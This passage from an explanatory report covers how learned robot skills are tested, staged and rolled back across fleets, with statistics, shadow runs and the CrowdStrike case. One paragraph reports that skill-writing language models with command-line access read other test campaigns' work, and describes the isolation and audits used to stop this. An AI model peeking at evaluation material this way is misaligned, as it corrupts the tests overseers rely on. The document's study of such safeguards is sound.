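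One version of the reaching skill affected success far more than any other module. When it controlled the robot alone for the whole task, it succeeded in 88% of attempts, while none of the other 15 modules exceeded 32%. Swapping it into the three sequences that lacked it raised their success rates from 16–31% to 68–77%. Swapping it out of the fourth reduced success from 71% to 12–40%. These gains and losses roughly cancelled when averaged over all the reaching-skill swaps, so a report giving only the average would have suggested that swapping made no difference.

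An improved skill also helps only if the robot gets far enough in the sequence to use it. In a second task, opening a door, a better grasping skill raised one sequence's success rate from zero to 83.3% in 30 trials. Improving the last skill in the same sequence made no difference because the robot failed before reaching it.

Qin and colleagues compared three main ways of deciding whether to accept a swap:

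- The single-skill test lets the new version control the robot alone for whole attempts. It accepts the swap if the new version's success rate is no more than 5 percentage points below the old one's.
- Full retesting runs the whole sequence with the new skill and applies a similar 5-point tolerance to its success rate.
- Selective retesting relies on the single-skill test if the two versions differ by at least 10 points, and otherwise runs the whole sequence.

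A swap counted as good only if the new sequence did strictly better than the old one over the 100 trials. Half of the 48 swaps did not meet that standard.

| Method | Correct decisions out of 48 | Bad swaps accepted out of 24 | Share of swaps that needed a full retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-skill test | 36 (75.0%) | 11 | 0% |
| Full retesting | 36 (75.0%) | 12 | 100% |
| Selective retesting | 39 (81.25%) | 9 | 50% |

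Full retesting was wrong a quarter of the time because of its 5-point tolerance. In all 12 mistakes, the new sequence did slightly worse than the old one or exactly as well, and still passed. With no tolerance, full retesting would have been almost perfect by definition, because the correct answers came from the same trials.

The table doesn't show that selective retesting is more accurate than full retesting. The two methods disagreed on only three swaps, which could be chance. When the researchers took decisions from one half of the trials and correct answers from the other half, selective retesting scored 68.8%, and 77.1% with the halves swapped, against 70.8% and 72.9% for the single-skill test. An earlier version of the study used 30 trials per test and put full retesting well ahead of the single-skill test, at 87.5% to 64.6%. That lead disappeared with 100 trials because the more precise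 measurements revealed more small drops within the tolerance. The safest conclusion is that skipping half of the full retests did no measurable harm on this task. Even the best method accepted nine of the 24 bad swaps.

The number of attempts saved also depends on how many of a fleet's sequences use each skill. The table shows the single-skill test as needing no extra attempts because the same score is reused for every sequence containing that skill, but each new version still needs 100 attempts. If a skill appears in only one sequence, testing it alone takes as many attempts as testing the sequence once.

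The "reaching" skill is another reason for caution, because it can put the peg in the hole by itself and so evidently does more than reach. The study shares a simulation framework with *Evolving Skill Modules*, which reports that modules labelled as phases of the task had all trained on the whole task. If the same is true here, the single-skill test probably predicts the sequence better than it would in most fleets. A real grasping skill can't finish a packing job alone, so its testers would have to score something narrower, such as whether the object stays in the gripper.

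Two other shortcuts failed. The first was to look for the skill whose movements differed most from those of its siblings, on the theory that an unusually good skill would move unusually, but the best reaching skill ranked third out of four. The second was to rerun only the tests that depend on changed files, as software engineers do. The training code was identical for every version and the hash of the weights changed every time, so this rule selected no tests if it tracked the code and all of them if it tracked the weights.

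### What 95 successes in 100 prove

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test. A language model writes a skill as code for a simulated two-armed robot, tries it out and repairs it. The system then freezes the skill and records its hashes before drawing new table layouts for the test. To pass, the skill must succeed in 95% of attempts without any safety aborts, emergency stops by the software that monitors the robot's workspace, joints and grip.

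Seven skills passed, from four of the seven tasks. The other three tasks produced no passing skills in 18 campaigns. On the hardest task, every campaign scored 78 to 95 out of 100 but had 3 to 16 safety aborts. A gate based only on success would have passed the best of them.

Even a pass fits a range of true success rates, as the phone-packing result did. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate that range. Its lower limit is

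[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 95 successes in 100, the lower limit is 88.8% and the upper limit 97.8%. A developer can therefore report a pass at 95% for a skill that really fails one time in ten.

The exam can also give the wrong result by chance. A skill with a true success rate of 90% has about a 6% chance of scoring 95 or more and passing, while one with a true rate of exactly 95% has about a 38% chance of failing.

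The limits are more serious for safety. As Bai and colleagues point out, 100 attempts without an abort show only that the true abort rate is probably below 3.6%. A skill that aborts once in every 100 attempts would complete the exam without aborting about 37% of the time. Lowering the bound from 3.6% to 0.1% would take about 3,700 consecutive attempts without an abort. This is feasible in a simulator, but a real robot that takes two to three minutes per attempt would need between 120 and 190 hours. The count would arguably have to start again after any software change that affected the skill.

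### Why a test wears out

A gate gets weaker with repeated use, partly because a version can pass by luck. Suppose a developer submits 12 versions, each with a true success rate of 90%. Each has a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100, but the chance that at least one of them does is about a half. Drawing new layouts for every exam doesn't prevent this, because each exam is another chance to get lucky. If the developer sends the signers only the passing report, the signers can't tell that 11 other versions failed.

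Developers can also tailor a skill to the test. If they see which layouts caused failures and repair the skill for those layouts, the score goes up even if the skill is no better anywhere else. This needn't be dishonest, since studying failures is the normal way to improve a skill. Language models that write skills can go further. Bai and colleagues found that models with command-line access read the work of other campaigns when nothing stopped them.

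To guard against this, their protocol isolates the model that writes the skill and audits its sessions. During development, it validates the skill on a second set of layouts but withholds the results from the model. The exam layouts are generated only after the skill is frozen, and every exam runs to the end, so nobody can stop one while the score looks good. A tamper-evident ledger includes failed campaigns. Later, three of the frozen skills succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts on more new layouts, which suggests that their exam results were not just luck. These later trials used the same simulator, though, so they don't test whether the skills would work on a real table.

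A fleet operator could adopt most of these rules. The test reports in a manifest could list every earlier attempt at the gate, including the failures. The version that passed could then take one more test on new layouts before anyone signs it. This is harder with real robots than in simulation because somebody has to set out the new layouts by hand.

### From test results to a release decision

A test report is of little use if it belongs to a different file from the one being released. Robot teams often keep recordings, training scripts and test results in separate places and rely on memory to connect them. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes open-source software that records these connections as a policy is repeatedly retrained.

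Before training, the software locks the dataset by saving a fixed list of the recordings and their hashes. After training, another record links the hash of the new weights to that dataset, the parent version and the training code version. The test summary then lists successes, the stage at which failures happened, safety problems, and anything the new policy does worse than its ancestors. The software uses this summary to write a deployment ticket that recommends deploying, holding, rolling back or collecting more data. The ticket identifies the exact policy by its hash and gives a version to return to.

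These records could fill the parent version, test evidence and rollback target fields of a propagation manifest. An operator could also use the lineage in them to find other versions trained on the same bad recordings.

The ticket is only advice. It includes an approval status, so a team can leave the release to a person. That seems wise, because language models write much of the material behind the recommendation. Fixed rules check the hashes and pass marks, but a model interprets the recordings and can misread a scene in which one object hides another.

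The experiments mainly tested how well the software judges recordings and prepares training data. It assigned 482 of 500 recordings to the same use as a panel of experts did. It let about 2% of the recordings the experts had rejected (4 of 194) into the main training set, while a vision model that only watched the videos let in 16%. Across eight tasks, policies trained on data the software selected succeeded in 92.7% of trials, against 93.1% for policies trained on data the experts selected. This is good evidence that the software can take over much of the routine review. However, the experiments didn't separately measure how good its advice to deploy or hold is, and nobody has yet tried the software on a distributed fleet.

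According to *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, a recent survey of humanoid robots that keep improving after deployment proposes that every update pass a sequence of gates before it takes effect. People would keep the power to return the robot to a version they know to be good. The survey also notes that no benchmark exists specifically for humanoids that change their own skills, so developers have no standard way to compare one sequence of gates with another.

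## Trying and replacing a skill on one robot

Version 14 of the grasping skill has passed its gate, and the first robot has checked the manifest and downloaded the file, but version 13 still controls the gripper. The operator now has to find out whether version 14 works on this robot, and must be able to restore version 13 if it doesn't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical order for such trials: tests on held-out scenarios and in simulators, then a shadow run, then a limited canary release, and full release only after tests of monitoring and rollback. In a shadow run, the new policy computes and logs commands while the old one still controls the machine.

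### Two slots

The usual protection against a failed installation is to give the robot two slots, each large enough for a complete version. The robot runs from one slot while the new version goes into the other. In the robotics forum post *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, hadiaali asked how other engineers do this for the small computers that control motors and safety functions. For hadiaali, updating those by cable was annoying with three robots and would take a full day with 30.

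In one reply, an engineer describes writing the new software to the second slot and starting it directly, while keeping the old slot as the power-on default until the new software passes its tests. If the new software freezes before then, switching the robot off and on brings back the old version. The engineer's team shuts down the robot's other software during the update. Another respondent recommends taking the robot out of service, because rewriting motor and safety software on a working machine is risky. Some respondents build update tools, and one of them has not yet used the two-slot method in production, so the thread is better evidence of what engineers prefer than of how reliable the method is.

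A learned skill is easier to replace than motor software. Two versions of a 14 GB skill take up 28 GB, and the robot can load the new one while it works with the old one. *LITHE* (2026), a system for replacing control programs on a running robot, also separates loading from activation. One processor core loads the new program, and the core that runs the control loop then switches to it in a single operation, so the robot never runs a mix of the two. Values such as the accumulated position error stay in shared memory, so the new program can continue from them without a jump in its output. A new neural network may not be able to use the old one's internal values, so a robot should preferably change policies between tasks.

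### Checking whether the skill fits

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose four compatibility checks for a new version of a skill.

| Check | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Can the robot's existing software call the new version? | The skill now needs the object's weight, which the planner doesn't supply |
| Policy | Do the robot's rules cover everything the new version may do? | The skill asks for direct access to the motors |
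| Behaviour | Do success, timing, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries stay acceptable compared with the old version? | The skill succeeds more often but retries far more |
| Recovery | Can the robot still stop safely and return to the old version? | The skill drops a step that the rollback procedure needs |

A version that fails the interface check goes no further. One that fails on behaviour stays in isolated tests, and one with weak recovery may take control of the robot only with close monitoring and a rollback ready.

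Qin and colleagues illustrate the last two checks with a grasping skill whose new version grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check before each grasp. The new version succeeds more often, and every movement stays within the force limit, so a monitor that checks one action at a time detects no violation. But the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the rollback procedure relied on the skipped alignment check.

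The robot's calibration needs a physical test. In the simulations of *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), one policy's success rate fell from 96% to 47% when errors in the controller's own position readings produced motion errors at the 2 cm setting. Corrupting only the arm position reported to the policy made no difference, apparently because the policy located the arm in the camera images. Checking the policy's input data would therefore miss the error in the controller's readings. The robot has to move its arm to a known point so that a person or a camera can measure where it ends up.

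### Running in shadow

During the shadow run, version 14 receives the same camera images as version 13, but its commands go only to a log. The operator can look for commands that break a limit, arrive too late or differ sharply from those of version 13. This tests the new version with the robot's own cameras, lighting and objects, at no physical risk. It requires a computer that can run both versions at full speed. If the robot's computer can't, version 14 can process recorded images elsewhere, but then the operator doesn't learn whether it runs fast enough on the robot.

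The main weakness is that version 14 is never tested on the results of its own commands. If it would have moved the gripper 1 cm further left than version 13 did, the next image still shows the gripper where version 13 put it. Version 14's small errors therefore can't build up over a whole grasp, as they would if it controlled the robot.

Contact is the hardest part to judge. Whether a bottle slips, bends or cracks depends on forces and friction that arise only when the fingers close. The log may show that version 14 would have squeezed harder, but not whether the bottle would have broken. It also can't show extra wear on the gripper or how a person nearby would have reacted to a faster movement.

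The size of a difference between the two versions is a poor guide to its importance. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) found that whether small errors in simulated robots' movements grow or die out depends partly on the situation. A 5 mm difference might be harmless in free air but jam a part at the mouth of a narrow slot. A program given the camera images and joint positions could tell, better than chance, which situations make errors grow, but it was much worse at predicting by how much.

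A trial on a real arm supports this caution. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hochedel and Lalonde (2026) adapted OpenVLA and a later variant to a UR5e, a common industrial arm. The models looked promising in offline tests but became unstable when they controlled the arm. The causes included mismatched coordinate systems, poor timing between images and arm data, and inconsistent image processing. A shadow run might catch some of these problems, since commands in the wrong coordinate system would probably point the wrong way, but Hochedel and Lalonde did not test that.

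### Provisional activation

After the shadow run, version 14 takes control on a trial basis, with version 13 still loaded. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a suitable arrangement, in which a monitor can take control from an advanced controller and give it to a verified fallback. It also discusses leases, which are permissions that expire unless renewed. A lease must be long enough to allow for renewal delays but short enough to leave the fallback time to act. If the monitor that renews version 14's lease crashes, the lease expires and the fallback takes over.

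The switch can be very fast. *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports delays of less than 0.1 milliseconds when switching between conventional controllers, and suggests the method for learned policies as well. But if version 14 is stopped with a bottle half-lifted, version 13 may never have trained from the position in which the arm was left. The same problem arises when one skill hands over to another in a sequence. A simpler fallback is probably safer, such as holding still, or lowering the bottle and opening the gripper. Version 13 can then resume from a normal starting position.

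In *Governed Capability Evolution*, the monitor can let the new version continue, restrict it, call a person, or roll it back. A rollback can remove the version entirely, send it back for more tests in isolation or shadow mode, or confine it to less risky places. If the trial goes well, version 14 becomes the default and version 13 stays in the second slot.

A trial on one robot takes too long to reveal rare faults. In the invented fleet, the faulty version causes an average of one incident per 2,000 skill-hours, or one every 200 days for a robot working 10 hours a day. A one-robot trial is better suited to finding a bad installation, a calibration problem or a serious fault that appears within hours.

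### The whole sequence in simulation

Qin and colleagues tested their compatibility checks and the later stages on a simulated arm with three skills: grasping, aligning and placing. For each skill they prepared six harmless new versions and eight faulty ones. The checks let all 18 harmless versions through and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones. The researchers report that the later stages caught the other six.

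This test is smaller than it appears, because the scores were identical for all three skills and the result amounts to catching six of eight faults. The researchers also acknowledge that they designed the faults to violate the properties that the checks measure. None of the rejections came from the recovery check. The result also depended heavily on the pass marks. Lowering them by 10% cut the share of faulty versions blocked from 75% to 37.5%, and raising them by 10% increased it to 100%.

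A second experiment compared three ways of handling a series of updates. The figures are averages over 15 runs, taken from the last of six rounds.

| Strategy | Task success | Activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour | Trials that broke or nearly broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Install every new version at once | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Full sequence of checks and trials | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

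The difference in unsafe behaviour is large and unlikely to be due to chance. On these averages, Qin and colleagues' sequence kept only 1.9 of the 7.4 percentage points gained by installing everything, about a quarter, though they conclude that it keeps most of the benefit of updating. Success varied so much between runs, however, that the true share could be much higher or lower.

The sequence may also have rejected many good versions. In a further test with three levels of strictness, it caught every faulty version, yet the paper gives a "false accept rate" of 54% to 64%. By the paper's definition, that would mean most faulty versions got through, which contradicts the finding that all of them were caught. The accompanying explanation describes stricter settings rejecting more versions, including good ones, so the figure may be the share of good versions rejected. If so, the sequence rejected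 more than half of them.

Shadow runs detected 40% of the regressions found before activation, and isolated tests detected the rest. Only the shadow runs revealed unstable retrying. But the new version ran in a parallel simulator, where it may have been able to make its own attempts and fail. If a real robot only logs the new version's commands, that version never fails a grasp and has nothing to retry. The 40% figure may therefore not apply to shadow runs on real robots.

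Rollback returned the robot to a safe working state in about 80% of attempts, which the researchers triggered with sensor noise, motor delays, unfamiliar object positions and all three together. A failure rate of one in five is high for a simulator that can restore an earlier state instantly. Qin and colleagues note that a physical arm would first have to reach a safe position, possibly while still touching something.

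They also estimated what each stage contributes, mostly from logs of the full sequence rather than by running the sequence with stages removed. For example, they estimated that rollback success would fall to 58.3% without the recovery check, but this is hard to reconcile with a screening test in which that check rejected nothing.

### ICAN-DEPLOY's frozen names and changing versions

A robot's safety certificate, insurance records and logs may all refer to it by an identity hash. If that hash covers the versions of the robot's skills, every trial of a new version changes the hash, and the records no longer match. In ICAN-DEPLOY, a system published in May 2026, Qin and colleagues avoid this by leaving skill versions out of the hash.

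The system keeps the names of the robot's skills, such as "grasp" and "place", in a list that it fixes when it creates the robot's identity. A second list holds the active version of each skill, and a third holds any version on trial. Only the names enter the hash:

identity hash = H(m_prompt ‖ h_env ‖ h_policy ‖ h_registry ‖ h_persona ‖ v_rt).

H is SHA-256, a standard hash function, and ‖ joins the items end to end. m_prompt is the text that tells the robot's software agent how to behave. h_env and h_policy are hashes of the rules for the robot's surroundings and its operation. h_registry is the hash of the skill names in alphabetical order, h_persona is the hash of a profile that the operator assigns, and v_rt is the version of the supervising software. Adding a skill or editing the rules gives the robot a new identity, but replacing one version of a skill with another does not.

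An update passes through a state machine, a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them. Qin and colleagues give the example of a robot replacing version 1.0.0 of its grasping skill with version 1.1.0.

| Stage | What happens | Active version | Version on trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | The system receives the request | 1.0.0 | None |
| Validating | It checks the version number and compatibility | 1.0.0 | None |
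| Shadow running | The new version runs in shadow | 1.0.0 | None |
| Shadow passed | The system logs the result | 1.0.0 | None |
| Canary running | The new version takes over provisionally | 1.0.0 | 1.1.0 |
| Canary promoted | The new version has met the trial's criteria | 1.0.0 | 1.1.0 |
| Promoted | The new version replaces the old one in a single operation | 1.1.0 | None |

The identity hash begins with 1a4bcc4f at every stage. A version that fails validation or the shadow run never reaches the trial. If it fails during the trial, the system moves to an eighth stage, "rolled back", where it clears the trial entry and keeps version 1.0.0.

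The researchers ran 100 such updates on a simulated Franka Panda robot arm. Each included a 30-second trial with five grasp requests. The hash was the same at all 400 points where they recorded it. In a comparison design that included versions in the hash, each of another 100 updates produced three hashes, one before the trial, one during it and one after promotion. They also crashed the monitoring program partway through 50 trials, and the system returned to the old version every time. When they removed the code that handles such crashes, the trial version stayed active in all 50 runs.

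### What the tests establish

Changing a version can't change the hash, because versions are not among the formula's inputs. Qin and colleagues also confirmed this with a proof and automated checks, but concede that "three independent corroborations of a tautology are still a tautology". They reply that the comparison design loses the property after a small change to the inputs, which is true but also follows from the choice of inputs. The tests do support a narrower claim, that the update software doesn't accidentally alter the rules, names or other items in the hash.

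The crash test is more informative, because the version without the protective code failed. But it covers only an error in the monitoring program while everything else keeps running. The system keeps its records of current trials in working memory, so a power cut would erase them. The researchers accept this because the trials are short. A second slot that leaves the old version as the default would help here.

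A 30-second trial is far too short to show whether a skill is safe. The faulty version in the invented fleet would have about a 1 in 240,000 chance of causing an incident in that time. Operators can set a longer trial, but the system would still promote a skill that nobody used during it. It would also leave out events still waiting for human review, and few reviews would finish within 30 seconds.

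### Should a certificate survive an update?

Qin and colleagues argue for a stable identity mainly because it avoids the work of constantly updating records. They imagine a million self-driving vehicles that each try one new version a week. If every trial changed a vehicle's identity, a million changes a week would have to reach the operator's certification database, the insurer, the regulator and the fleet's own list of trusted machines. Revalidating a certificate typically takes hours to days, and until then the records would not match. They accept that changing identities suit Uptane, because cars update rarely, but they expect robots with learned policies to update daily or more often.

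A certificate that stays valid through any change of behaviour may certify very little. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour can change while the identity stays the same: version 1.42.0 of a grasping skill could apply force much more aggressively than version 1.0.0 under the same hash. A certificate tied to that hash can cover the skill names, the rules and the supervising software, but not how the robot now grasps. The researchers leave that to other checks in their system, so the certificate's value depends on those checks. If the supervising software enforces a force limit that no skill can exceed, the certificate could reasonably cover that limit through many updates, but not whether the robot still holds bottles securely.

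The cost argument is also based on the number of vehicles, when it should arguably be based on the number of versions. If a million identical vehicles receive the same file, an examiner can test that file once, and computers can update the million records. Testing is presumably the expensive part, and a stable hash saves that expense only if nobody repeats the tests.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for networks of software agents, offers a possible compromise. It versions the description of what a capability does separately from the program that does it. A provider can replace the program under the same description as long as its inputs, outputs, side effects and behaviour remain compatible. Otherwise, the description needs a new version. If robots used this scheme, a certificate would remain valid after an update only when tests showed that the new skill stayed within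 the certified limits. Rare faults would still be hard to detect in those tests.

A robot could also have two kinds of identifier, a stable one for the machine and, for each skill, the file hash from the manifest. After a bottle broke, an investigator could see which robot broke it and which version of the skill it was running. ICAN-DEPLOY logs version changes, so the investigator could also find the version in its log, but an insurer or customer who checks only the identity hash would not know that the skill had changed.

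## Choosing which robots receive an update first

Version 14 of the grasping skill has worked on one robot, and the operator wants to try it on 20. Choosing whichever 20 are free could waste the trial. The first cohort should do little harm if the skill is faulty, and it should reveal the faults that the rest of the fleet would encounter. Robots that suit one of these purposes are often poorly suited to the other.

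### Safe robots and typical robots

| Property | Safer choice for the first cohort | What that choice may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 robots rather than 200 | Rare faults, which take many skill-hours to appear |
| Hardware revision | The newest gripper, recently calibrated | Faults on older revisions and worn finger pads |
| Site | A test bay near the engineers | Cold rooms, poor lighting, weak network connections |
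| Task mix | Cardboard boxes | Glass and wet bottles |
| Nearness to people | A fenced area | A hand reaching in, or someone moving a bottle mid-grasp |
| Supervision | An engineer watching all day | Faults that grow worse when nobody steps in |

If the operator always made the safer choice, the cohort would be 20 new robots packing boxes behind a fence while an engineer watched. Version 14 could work well on those robots and still crush glass bottles on other robots with worn grippers.

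The operator can remove part of the conflict by bringing the difficult conditions to the safe place. It can put worn grippers and wet glass bottles in the fenced bay, but it can't reproduce the behaviour of people nearby or the lighting of a particular warehouse there.

To cover those conditions, the operator can divide the cohort into small groups. Eight of the 20 robots might work in the fenced bay, four in a cold store, four at a site with the oldest gripper revision, and four at packing stations near staff, running at reduced speed with an attendant present. The fenced group starts first. If its robots have problems on the first day, the other groups never receive the update.

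Drawing all 20 robots at random from the whole fleet would be less reliable. If 5% of the fleet has the oldest gripper revision, a random cohort of 20 has a 36% chance of including no robots with that gripper. CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* reports a similar concern about deployment rings, the software industry's term for successive cohorts. Microsoft's David Weston said the rings should prevent "false assumptions" about location, hardware and other factors.

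Four robots working 10 hours a day produce only 40 skill-hours a day, so a group that small can reveal only frequent faults. Deliberately choosing unusual robots also distorts the cohort's average. The oldest gripper revision accounts for 20% of this cohort but 5% of the fleet. To estimate the whole fleet's performance, the operator has to multiply each group's result by its share of the fleet and add up the products.

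### A better average and a worse gripper

Even a correctly weighted average can mislead. *Physical AI* gives a hypothetical example, without measurements, of a laboratory fleet about to receive a new policy for opening vial caps. A small set of robots, covering the hardware and work the policy is meant for, tries it under supervision while the others stay on the previous release. The operator decides in advance what levels of sample quality, contact force, motor temperature, human help and recovery time are acceptable. The trials include long runs with warm motors, because a cap may start to slip only after the fingers have heated up.

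*Physical AI* warns that a better fleet average can hide a regression on one gripper revision. Suppose, for example, that 80% of the robots have a newer gripper and 20% an older one, and that under the old policy the cap slips in 2% of attempts on both. If the new policy lowers the slip rate to 1% on the newer gripper but raises it to 4% on the older one, the fleet average falls from 2% to 1.6% even though the rate on the older gripper has doubled.

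An operator who checks each gripper revision separately can release the policy to the newer grippers only. The field for compatible bodies in a propagation manifest would keep it off the others. Checking many groups separately raises the number of false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%, so either each group needs a stricter threshold for raising an alarm or an alarm has to lead to more testing before a verdict.

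### Why some robots should keep the old version

During a release, as in the test at the gate, the old and new versions should be compared over the same period. If a customer switches from glass to plastic bottles in the week that version 14 arrives and incidents fall, a comparison with last month would make the update look responsible, even though robots still running version 13 would show the same fall.

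The trial robots and the comparison robots must also do similar work. Suppose version 13 succeeds in 99% of grasps in a warehouse full of boxes and 90% in a warehouse full of bottles. Version 14 is worse in both, at 98% and 88%. The engineers work at the box warehouse, so they put 18 of the 20 trial robots there and divide the comparison robots evenly between the warehouses. If every robot makes the same number of attempts, the trial robots average 97% with version 14 and the comparison robots average 94.5% with version 13. Version 14 then appears to be 2.5 percentage points better, even though it is worse in both warehouses.

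This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, which growing cohorts can also produce. If the cohort expands from 20 robots to 200 and then 2,000 as the Christmas rush begins, most of the data on version 14 will come from the rush, while a comparison group of constant size supplies data evenly from quiet and busy weeks. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system from Uber that avoids this by keeping the two groups the same size at each stage. In its example, 1% of users get a new feature on the first day and another 1% serve as the comparison. Both groups then grow to 5%, 20% and 50%, and on the fifth day everybody gets the feature. Zhao, Liu and Deb also warn that a test in a couple of cities can miss harm to users elsewhere.

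The simplest fair method is probably to match robots in pairs by site, gripper revision and task, then randomly choose one of each pair to get version 14. Both robots need the same supervision, because an attendant who watches only the new version may save bottles that would otherwise have broken, or may record small faults that nobody notices on the other robots.

Robots that work together can distort the comparison between versions. If a robot with version 14 hands badly placed bottles to one with version 13, some of the resulting drops will be counted against version 13. The operator can avoid this by assigning versions to whole work cells, so that every robot in a cell runs the same one.

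### A release procedure

The procedure below combines these ideas with the manifest and the tests on one robot. Its numbers are only illustrations.

1. Confirm that version 14 has passed its gate and its trial on one robot, that every chosen robot still holds version 13 in its second slot, and that a practice halt reaches all of them.
2. Before releasing anything, write down the groups, the events that count as incidents, the soak conditions and the largest acceptable difference from version 13.
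3. Match the robots or work cells, draw lots, and sign a manifest for the ones that will receive version 14.
4. Start the group that can do the least harm. If it has no trouble on the first day, start the others.
5. Count the skill-hours in each group and the conditions they cover. For the first 20 robots, the soak might require 800 skill-hours in all, at least 120 from each group, 500 grasps of wet bottles and 20 starts with cold motors.
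6. If the incidents meet the rule for stopping, halt the release. If a soak condition is still unmet, keep the cohort at its present size. Otherwise, compare each group with its partners on version 13 and promote version 14 for the groups where the difference is acceptable.
7. Set the size of the next cohort to the smallest of three numbers: ten times the present cohort, the number of robots that staff can supervise, and the number that the operator's limit on harm allows.
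8. Enlarge the comparison group to match and return to step 3. At the last stage, leave a few hundred robots on version 13 for some weeks, because otherwise there is nothing left to compare.

A soak measured only in days can end without any evidence. If the warehouse closes for a holiday, a five-day soak can pass without a single grasp. Skill-hours alone can also mislead, because robots can collect hundreds of them on easy boxes. Step 5 therefore also requires robots to use the skill under particular conditions, such as on wet bottles. If wet bottles are scarce that week, either the release waits or staff wet some for the test.

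The promotion rule needs complete records. *Physical AI* recommends counting aborted attempts in the success rate and showing any faults still unresolved when the report closes. Otherwise a version could look better because its worst failures were left out. It also recommends measuring usable output per scheduled hour and minutes of human help, since a version that succeeds more often may still get less work done if each recovery takes longer.

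### Fixed and adaptive schedules

The cohort sizes of 20, 200, 2,000 and 10,000 form a fixed schedule, which the operator chooses before any results arrive. An adaptive schedule uses the results to decide how far to expand. The methods here come from online software, where engineers release new features continually and can turn most of them off with a setting.

The system described by Zhao and colleagues watches a feature with a sequential test, a statistical test that engineers can check repeatedly without a growing risk of false alarms. They compare three ways of choosing the next stage:

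- A time-based schedule fixes the shares and the dates in advance. If no alarm sounds before the next date, the release expands.
- A power-based schedule calculates how many users the test needs to have, say, an 80% chance of detecting a 2% change within a week. It expands to that number, subject to a maximum for each stage. If the data already suggest a larger change, fewer users are enough to confirm it, so the schedule exposes fewer.
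- A risk-based schedule expands as far as a limit on harm permits.

The risk-based rule is

Pr(N × δ ≤ −C | data) ≤ R,

where N is the number of users exposed so far plus those in the next stage, δ is the change in the measured rate caused by the feature, C is the largest tolerable loss, and R is the accepted probability of reaching or exceeding it. Suppose that Uber wants no more than a 10% chance of losing trips from 1,000 users. If the data leave a 10% chance that the feature costs trips from at least 2% of its users, the limit is 1,000 / 0.02 = 50,000 users in total. As evidence accumulates that the feature is harmless, the plausible loss per user shrinks and the limit rises.

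Engineers who copy the method should check the formula for the next stage. As printed, it never gives a share below 50%, although the accompanying text describes 50% as the maximum. The formula seems to swap the minimum and maximum.

Zhao and colleagues tested the schedules on a week of data from a feature that had caused no regression. They randomly split the users 200 times for each test, and in half of the tests added an artificial change averaging 5% to the measured rate. The test ran every hour, and the release could expand once a day.

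| Schedule | Hours to detect the change | Hours to full release without the change | Trials with the change that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Fixed: 1%, 10%, 20%, 50% | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

All four schedules detected the change in at least 97% of trials and gave false alarms in no more than 1.5%. The risk-based schedule was the fastest in both situations, but in a second test with computer-generated data it exceeded the loss limit in about 10% of trials, against 5% for the slower fixed schedule. This is expected when the accepted probability is 10%, since the schedule uses the permitted risk to gain speed. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a fixed schedule, which is easy to understand and safe enough for most business uses.

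One method for reducing false alarms in apps carries over well to robots. The same user often opens an app many times, and treating each visit as independent evidence produced too many false alarms. The method divides the users into ten parts and recalculates the result with each part left out in turn, which shows how much the result depends on a few people. Robots have the same problem, because one badly calibrated arm may cause ten incidents.

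The schedules transfer less well to robots. The measured event occurred in about 70% of app sessions, and detecting the change took 9,000 to 11,000 observations on average. Incidents on robots are much rarer, and a cohort of 20 supplies only 200 skill-hours a day. Qin and colleagues object more broadly in *Governed Capability Evolution* that canary releases and similar patterns were designed for web services that keep no state between requests, while a robot may be halfway through a grasp when its software changes.

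A more ambitious approach is to let a program learn when to expand a release. In *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*, Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella (2022) model a release to 50 testers, then 1,000 users, then 10,000. They assume that the rate of finding defects is proportional to the number of users, so 1,000 users find them 20 times as fast as the testers. Defects found at later stages also cause more downtime, and each discovery sends the software back to the testers. The program uses a score that combines downtime and delivery time to learn how long to wait at each stage.

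Pritchard and colleagues replayed a record of 136 defects from about 25 hours of software testing. The learned schedules averaged about 2.8 times the downtime of the best fixed waiting times for the same delivery time, and about 2.7 times the delivery time for the same downtime. The comparison favors the fixed times, because the researchers found them by trying thousands of combinations on the complete record, which nobody has during a real release. Even so, the result gives no reason to let such a program control a robot release. The program learns partly by trying choices whose results it doesn't know, and on a robot fleet some of those choices would release an update too early. The researchers call their results preliminary, and the record did not come from a staged release.

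### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers with one faulty file. The company already had staged releases, but not for that kind of file.

CrowdStrike's customers run the Falcon sensor, a program that looks for signs of an attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of the sensor first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent out Rapid Response Content, small files that tell the sensor which behaviour to look for. These files contained settings rather than program code, and the company released them without stages.

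CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in one type of detection rule, which defined 21 fields while the sensor supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. A rule released on July 19 required that value, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

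Several checks had missed the mismatch. The tool that validated new rules also expected 21 values. All 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the last field, as did the rule in the stress test. Four earlier rules of the same type had worked normally since March, which CrowdStrike gives as one reason it was confident in the new ones.

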